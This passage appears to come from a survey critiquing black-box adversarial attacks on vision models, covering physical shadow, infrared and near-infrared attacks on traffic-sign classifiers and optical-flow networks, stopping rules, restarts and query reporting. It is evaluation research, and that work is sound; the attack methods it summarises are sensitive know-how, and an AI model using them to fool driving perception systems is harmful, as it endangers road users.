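| Target | Evolutionary success | Pixels changed | Random search success | Pixels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
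| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, untargeted | 84.4% | 15.0 | 83.5% | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, targeted | 44.2% | 18.4 | 44.2% | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, untargeted | 99.2% | 134.0 | 97.2% | 146.7 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet, untargeted | 98.2% | 113.4 | 97.7% | 135.1 |

(The published table gives the two CIFAR-10 goals the other way round, but its labels are probably swapped, since the accompanying text treats the targeted attacks as the harder ones.)

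The success rates are almost equal, and the evolutionary method's main advantage is that it changes fewer pixels. Even this advantage may come from tuning, because Williams and Li chose the method's mutation and crossover rates through a grid search on one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers used in the comparison, but left the random search at its original settings.

In their ablations, removing crossover made no difference to performance, and changing the crossover rate had little effect. This isn't surprising in a population of only two, whose members soon become alike. The mutation rate had a large effect, and lowering it during the attack gave high success rates more reliably than keeping it fixed. This evolutionary method therefore behaves much like a local random search, and the advantage of a falling mutation rate supports the idea behind Zimmer and colleagues' schedule. These results don't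 rule out a benefit from crossover in a larger population, which would have to divide the same number of queries among more candidates.

### Searching in the physical environment

All these comparisons scored digital inputs. Even for their physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues searched on rendered images and used the real scene only to check the results. They applied expectation over transformation, allowed 2,500 queries, and spent about four minutes on each pattern. Indoors, all ten patterns succeeded for each of five attack goals. Outdoors, the numbers of successes for the five goals were nine, eight, ten, ten and ten. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. In videos from a car moving at 10 or 30 km/h, the intended error occurred in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames.

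The freedom to place squares anywhere also makes the patterns easier to detect. Zimmer and colleagues built a defence that counts the shapes in an image and rejects images with too many. It cut the attack's success rate to 2.05% on still images and 25.3% on images from the moving car. However, they chose the thresholds on the same images and don't report a search that tries to keep the number of shapes low. Adversarial training helped much less, reducing the digital success rate on GTSRB from 95.16% to 62.89%.

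You, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, ran the search in the physical environment. Their targets were RAFT and PWC-Net, two networks that estimate how each part of a picture moves between video frames. The attack parameters are the brightness levels of nine infrared lights on a moving plate, each between 0 and 1. A genetic algorithm sets the lights, the camera takes a real frame, and the network's output determines the score for that setting. The search needs no renderer, so differences between simulated and real scenes cannot spoil the result.

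But a physical search is slow. At 30 frames a second, testing 1,000 candidates would take at least 33 seconds for one plate position. You et al. therefore stop the plate on its track while the genetic algorithm runs. They use the resulting light settings to train a small network that can produce new settings between frames. Its only input is the previous light setting, so it doesn't respond to the camera's images during the live attack.

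They controlled the lighting by working in a closed box with adjustable lamps. They don't describe scoring any candidate more than once, so camera noise could still make a mediocre setting look like the best. Searching in the real scene exposes every candidate to that noise, but doesn't guarantee that the selected one will work reliably despite it.

The main measure, average invisibility, is close to 1 when the estimated motion is blank. It was already high without an attack, probably because most of the frame doesn't move. RAFT refines its estimate over several passes, and the effect of the attack depended on their number:

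| Refinement passes | Invisibility without attack | Invisibility under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.935 |
| 9 | 0.813 | 0.935 |
| 15 | 0.814 | 0.912 |

A value of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the attack succeeded 90% of the time. The second measure is one minus the average local variance of the estimated motion. A high value means that the estimate is uniform, although You et al. interpret it as chaotic motion. A blank output therefore scores well on both measures. They report a margin for every average, but not the number of trials averaged, the population size or the number of generations.

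They also don't compare the genetic algorithm with any other search. Its starting candidates already alternate between dim and bright lights from one frame to the next, because the target networks rely on an object's brightness staying constant. Removing the part of the score that rewards this flashing reduced invisibility on RAFT from 0.900 to 0.869, the largest drop among the three terms they tested. Alternating the lights without any search would be the obvious baseline, and it might account for much of the effect.

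## When the search stops

A search that stops at its first success saves queries, but the perturbation it finds may work only on the exact image tested. The stopping rule therefore affects how reliable the perturbation is, as well as the success rates and query counts a study reports.

### The rules in use

Six rules are common:

- First misclassification: the search ends when the model returns a wrong label or, in a targeted attack, the chosen one.
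- Iteration limit: it ends after a fixed number of rounds.
- Query budget: it ends after a fixed number of submissions to the model.
- Confidence threshold: it ends when a score passes a set value, for example when a detector's confidence in a person falls below 0.5.
- Lack of improvement: it ends when the best score has stayed the same for a set number of rounds.
- Restarts: after a failure, the search begins again from new random candidates, up to a set number of runs.

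Most attacks combine a test for success with a limit on effort:

| Attack | Perturbation | Ends early if | Otherwise ends after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | Shadow | the label changes | an iteration limit, with up to five runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Reflected light | the label changes | 200 iterations |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Near-infrared squares | the margin falls below zero | a query budget |
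| Hu and colleagues | One infrared pattern for a whole dataset | never | 10 iterations |
| Mosli and colleagues | Changed pixels | the fitness passes a threshold, or 20 iterations bring no improvement | an iteration limit |

Hu and colleagues' swarm search always scores 50 starting designs and 500 later ones, however easy the detector is to fool, because there is no single image whose misclassification could end the search. On 150 images with ten random transformations each, those 550 designs would take 825,000 queries. The fixed length makes the effort equal across detectors, but the search may stop while the designs are still improving.

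A lack-of-improvement rule saves queries that a converged swarm would waste, and a restart can then use them. But the rule can also stop a search that has only been unlucky. If each iteration has a 5% chance of beating the best score, 20 iterations in a row will bring no improvement 36% of the time, compared with about 1% if the chance is 20%. Noise makes stopping too early more likely, because one lucky reading can set a best score that equally good candidates don't beat. Mosli and colleagues removed early termination for targeted attacks, which are harder, and let the search run for up to 300 iterations.

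Even "the label changes" has two meanings. Zhong and colleagues' shadow search compares the new label with the true one, while Wang and colleagues' reflected-light search compares it with the model's prediction for the clean image. If a classifier already misreads a clean "30" sign as "80", the shadow search will probably succeed with its first triangle. The reflected-light search will continue until the prediction changes, and will count a change to the correct "30" as a success.

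### Low confidence and negative margins

The shadow attack minimises the true class's confidence score, but a low score doesn't guarantee a changed label. The LISA classifier has 16 classes. If the true class scores 0.07 and the other 15 share the remaining 0.93 equally, each of them scores 0.062, so the predicted label is still correct. The label can also change while the true class's score is much higher, for example when it scores 0.49 and another class scores 0.50.

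If the scores of *C* classes add up to 1, a true-class score above 1/2 guarantees a correct label, and a score below 1/*C* guarantees an error. Between these limits, the label depends on the highest score among the other classes. The lower limit is 0.0625 for LISA and about 0.023 for the 43 classes of GTSRB, so a threshold strict enough to guarantee an error would reject many images that the classifier does mislabel.

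The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative exactly when another class scores higher. It is +0.008 in the first example and −0.01 in the second. Zimmer and colleagues can therefore use the margin both to guide the search and to decide when to stop it.

Zhong and colleagues check the label separately, so their search doesn't stop while the image it tests is still classified correctly. A search that checks only a confidence threshold can. The fitness in Mosli and colleagues' attack is the change in confidence minus a small penalty for altering the image. If the clean image scored 0.98 and the fitness threshold were 0.6, an untargeted search would, ignoring the penalty, stop once the true class fell below 0.38, even if no other class had overtaken it.

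Attacks on detectors have a similar problem when the search averages over many images. Hu and colleagues minimise the mean confidence but count a success only when a person's confidence falls below 0.5. A pattern that lowers every person's confidence to 0.55 has a mean of 0.55 and no successes. Another that lowers half of them to 0.45 and leaves the rest at 0.90 has a mean of 0.675 and a success rate of 50%. The swarm would select the first pattern because its mean is lower.

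Averaging also weakens the margin's guarantee, because a negative average ensures only that at least one view is misclassified. Suppose one transformed view of a sign has a margin of −0.9 and four others have margins of 0.2. The average is −0.02, although the model classifies four of the five views correctly. Zimmer and colleagues minimise an average margin for their physical attacks, so a search that stopped as soon as it turned negative could accept a pattern that works in only one of five views.

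The shadow attack's label check has a different weakness. As Zhong and colleagues write it, the check applies to the untransformed image, so the transformed copies guide the search but don't affect when it stops. A tester could instead guide the search with the average margin, which changes gradually, and stop once a chosen share of views is misclassified, such as 10 out of 11.

### First successes under noise

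A search that stops as soon as the margin turns negative may stop very close to zero. If the margin is −0.01 and camera noise shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.05, the correct label returns 42% of the time. At a margin of −0.10, it returns only 2% of the time. Requiring a margin of −0.10 before stopping makes this reversal less likely and takes few extra queries. The final margin can also be far below zero by luck, because switching a grid cell or moving a shadow by a pixel can change the score a lot.

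Testing each candidate on several random views helps, but a search that tests many candidates gives weak ones many chances to pass. Suppose it tests 100 candidates, each of which fools the model on 20% of random views, and accepts any that succeeds on three views out of three. A single candidate passes with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The probability that at least one of the 100 passes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

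The search would then report three successes out of three for a perturbation that fails on four views out of five.

Retesting a candidate on fresh views, drawn only after it has passed, sharply reduces this error. The table compares several acceptance rules. A strong candidate is one that works on 90% of views.

| Acceptance rule | At least one of 100 weak candidates passes | A strong candidate passes |
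| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 success in 1 view | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 3 in 3 | 55% | 73% |
| 5 in 5 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 3 in 3, then at least 8 in 10 fresh views | 0.006% | 68% |

The two-stage rule is better than "5 in 5" on both measures and needs few extra queries. If the program drops a candidate as soon as it fails once in the first stage, a weak candidate takes 1.24 queries on average. Only 0.8 of the 100 weak candidates reach the second stage on average, which adds about eight queries to the roughly 124 used in the first.

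The opening successes shouldn't count towards the reported success rate, because the search selected the candidate for having them. If a candidate passes with three out of three and then succeeds on eight of ten fresh views, the fair estimate is 8 out of 10, not 11 out of 13. Reusing the same transformations for every candidate makes comparisons less noisy, but the winner may be suited to those particular transformations, so fresh views are even more important in that case.

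These calculations treat views as independent, but neighbouring video frames are not, because they share the same light, camera and sign. A hundred frames from one approach to the sign may therefore contain much less information than a hundred separate photographs.

*Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences* (2025) measures success over whole image sequences, in which a sign appears from varying distances. The attack uses a genetic algorithm to choose a shadow's geometry and opacity, and the shadow's scale then changes over the sequence. The success rate in such a test depends heavily on the rule for combining frames. If the sign had an independent 90% chance of being misclassified in each of ten frames, it would be misclassified in all ten 35% of the time, but in at least six 99.8% of the time.

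### Strengthening the wrong label

Zhong and colleagues respond to fragile successes with a second run, which they call prediction stabilisation. The first run finds a shadow that produces some wrong label *w*. The second run then maximises the average score of that label over transformed images,

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[f_w(t(R(x,p)))\big],$$

on the condition that the model still predicts *w*. In effect, the attacker lets the first run choose the wrong label and then treats it as a target.

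The goal is to defeat a vote over several frames. Suppose five frames of a "speed limit 25" sign produce the labels 25, 25, 30, 35 and 45. The model is wrong in three frames, but "25" still has the most votes. If all three errors were "35", the vote would return "35". An untargeted margin doesn't distinguish between these cases, because any wrong label counts as a success.

A high average for one wrong label is also stronger evidence of misclassification than a low average for the true one. If label *w* averages 0.80 over the views, it must score above 0.5 in at least 60% of them. If it averages 0.95, it must do so in at least 90%. But a true-class average of 0.20 is possible with no errors. With 16 classes, the true class could score 0.20 in every view while each of the others scores about 0.053.

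These guarantees cover only the views that the search averages over. With a small sample of random transformations, the second run can find a shadow that works on those few but may fail on others, so the shadow still needs testing on new transformations.

In Zhong and colleagues' videos, the most common wrong label appeared in 71% to 96% of frames. They don't report the same tests without the second run, so its effect is unknown. They also don't say when the second run stops. The label is already wrong when it starts, so a changed label can't be the stopping condition, and the run presumably continues to its iteration limit. The published averages of 91 and 127 queries come from the digital attack and don't include the queries used in this run.

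Another way to strengthen a perturbation is to keep searching after the first success. Zimmer and colleagues did this when they tested whether patterns made for one classifier also fooled others. They turned off early stopping and used all 1,000 queries on every image, which can push the margin well below zero. Patterns made for their simple traffic-sign network fooled a ResNet-50 in 74.9% of cases and two larger networks in about 58%.

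On the simple network itself, the longer search succeeded on 95.16% of images, against 95.07% in the main experiment with early stopping, a difference of one image out of 1,075. This is expected, since queries made after a success on one image can't turn a failure on another into a success. Any benefit of the longer search should appear in the transfer results, but Zimmer and colleagues don't report transfer results for patterns from searches that stopped early.

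### What restarts add

A swarm can converge on a poor triangle, and a restart gives it a new set of starting points. If every run on every image succeeded independently with probability *q*, the success rate after *n* runs would be

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

The shadow attack succeeded on 95.91% of LISA images and 87.76% of GTSRB images with a single run. The formula predicts more than 99.99% on both datasets with five runs, but the actual rates were much lower. The last two columns below, calculated from the published rates, give the average chance that each additional run succeeded on an image where all earlier runs had failed.

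| Runs allowed | LISA success | GTSRB success | LISA, per additional run | GTSRB, per additional run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.91% | 87.76% | – | – |
| 5 | 98.36% | 90.74% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 98.50% | 91.76% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 99.05% | 92.81% | 1.1% | 0.34% |
| 100 | 99.18% | 93.22% | 0.29% | 0.12% |

The formula fails because images differ in difficulty. If image *i* has its own success probability $q_i$, the expected success rate is $1 - \mathbb{E}[(1 - q_i)^n]$, which is lower than the formula gives for the average *q* whenever the $q_i$ differ. Suppose each run has a 90% chance of success on half the images and a 10% chance on the other half. With the average of 50%, the formula predicts 96.9% success after five runs. The true figure is 70.5%, because all five runs fail on most of the hard images.

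The falling chances in the table fit this explanation. The first run succeeds on nearly all the easy images, so a growing proportion of those left for later runs are hard. The counts are small on LISA, where the percentages match a test set of 733 images. If that is the correct size, the attack failed on 30 images with one run, 12 with five, 11 with ten, 7 with fifty and 6 with a hundred.

Zhong and colleagues use five runs in practice to balance success against computing time. The GTSRB figures support that choice. If the gains were spread evenly between the published points, going from five runs to 100 took roughly 280 extra runs for each additional image fooled.

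They also read the small gains beyond five runs as evidence that the swarm is effective. That would follow if the surviving images had no adversarial triangles, but the gains would be just as small if the swarm kept missing the same rare triangles. On one image, 100 failed runs show with 95% confidence only that a run's chance of success is below about 3%.

An exhaustive search can distinguish the two explanations. Testing every triangle takes about two days per image, so the six LISA images left after 100 runs would take about twelve days. GTSRB has more failures, so it is more practical to start there with the coarse grid of 41,664 triangles. If the grid search found adversarial triangles on many of those images, that would show that the swarm had missed them.

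### What query averages leave out

Averaging query counts over only the successful attacks leaves out the images that took the most queries. Zimmer and colleagues' tests in brighter light show how much this can matter. The attack was meant to make a classifier read German speed limit signs as the lowest limit, and it succeeded less often as the light increased. The last column is calculated by counting each failure as 1,000 queries.

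| Ambient light (lux) | Success | Published mean queries | Mean over successes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 96.10% | 128 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 95.62% | 135 | 96 |
| 2,000 | 92.48% | 177 | 110 |
| 3,000 | 81.43% | 300 | 141 |
| 4,000 | 41.05% | 672 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 4.67% | 965 | 247 |

At 5,000 lux the attack almost always fails, and the published mean of 965 reflects that. A mean over successes alone would be 247, which would make the attack look fairly efficient. The published means almost certainly include the failures, because some of them are close to 1,000.

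However, including failures makes the mean depend heavily on the query budget. At 5,000 lux, doubling the budget to 2,000 queries would raise the mean to about 1,918 even if the extra queries produced no more successes.

Zhong and colleagues report the mean number of queries over successful attacks only, and they don't give the iteration limit, so readers can't calculate the mean over all images. This matters little for the original LISA classifier, where the attack failed on only 1.77% of images. If each failure used 5,000 queries, the mean over all images would be about 178 instead of 91. For the retrained classifier, where the attack failed on 40.93%, it would be about 2,550 instead of 850. It also isn't clear whether the count for a success on the third run, for example, includes the queries from the two failed runs.

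The timing of the success check also affects the number of queries used. Local random search submits one candidate at a time and can check each result immediately, while a population method may check only after scoring every candidate in the population. If one candidate in ten fools the model, the first success takes ten queries on average, but a program that waits for a whole swarm of 50 particles will have used 50.

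Mosli and colleagues check the fitness threshold only between complete iterations, but with ten particles this delays stopping by at most nine evaluations. The delay could be much longer in Wang and colleagues' reflected-light attack, because the published algorithm checks for a changed label after updating the whole swarm, and one iteration can cover 2,500 images. If 1% of those images fooled the model, checking each in turn would find a success after about 100 queries instead of 2,500. For a fair comparison, a tester should record the number of queries up to the first success, even if the program finishes the iteration.

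### Failure within a budget

A failed search shows only that this search found no error with this number of queries. Zhong and colleagues call the attack's failure rate "robustness". *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a defence against shadow attacks, repeats the figures for the retrained classifiers as 40% robustness on LISA and 25% on GTSRB. Figures in that form don't show that they depend on the search.

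They would probably fall with a longer search. On the original classifiers, increasing the runs from five to 100 halved the failures on LISA and cut them by about a quarter on GTSRB. Nobody has published the same test for the retrained classifiers.

If 1,000 triangles chosen purely at random all fail to fool the model, more than 500,000 of the 178 million possible triangles could still be adversarial, because the failures show only that the adversarial share is below about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. No equally simple limit applies to a swarm, because each position depends on earlier results. A failed swarm search may be more informative than a failed random search if the scores guided the particles well, or less informative if the particles converged early and submitted the same few triangles repeatedly.

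A budget still makes sense when the question is about a particular attacker. If a service locks an account after 1,000 queries, the success rate at 1,000 queries is what matters for an attacker with one account. An owner who wants to know whether errors exist has no reason to stop searching at that limit.

### Success by number of queries

A curve of success against queries avoids most of these problems. Let $T_i$ be the number of queries that the attack needed on image *i*, and treat it as infinite if the attack never succeeded. For a test set *S*, the curve is

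$$F(b) = \frac{\text{number of images in } S \text{ with } T_i \le b}{|S|},$$

the share of images fooled within *b* queries.

In an invented test on ten images, the attack succeeds after 12, 20, 35, 60, 90, 150, 300 and 700 queries, and fails on two images after 1,000. The same ten searches give very different summaries depending on where one draws the line:

| Budget | Success | Mean over successes | Mean over all, with failures at the budget |
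| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50% | 43 | 72 |
| 200 | 60% | 61 | 117 |
| 500 | 70% | 95 | 217 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 171 | 337 |

A paper that reported a mean of 43 queries and another that reported 171 could be describing the same attack. The curve contains every row of this table. Even the mean over all images can be read from it, since for a budget of *B* queries

$$\text{mean} = \sum_{b=0}^{B-1} \big(1 - F(b)\big),$$

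which is the area above the curve.

Curves also show when the ranking of two methods depends on the budget, which a single success rate or mean would not show. One method might fool 60% of images within 50 queries and 80% within 1,000, while another fools 20% and 95%. The first is better for an attacker with few queries and the second for a thorough test. In Zimmer and colleagues' comparison, the swarm's successes came sooner but local random search succeeded more often, so those two curves may well cross.

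To draw comparable curves, a tester should give every method the same images, the same definition of success and the same maximum budget. Queries for transformed copies, confirmation views and restarts all count toward that budget. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much each curve varies.

One long run usually gives the whole curve, because the tester can read off the result at any smaller budget. But this doesn't work if the search itself depends on the budget. Zimmer and colleagues' schedule, for example, replaces fewer squares as the budget runs out. With 64 squares, step 500 replaces 6 squares if the budget is 1,000 queries but 16 if it is 2,500. A swarm search also depends on the budget if its inertia weight falls towards an iteration limit. Such methods need a separate set of runs for each budget, and the curve should join the results from budgets fixed in advance,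 such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 queries.
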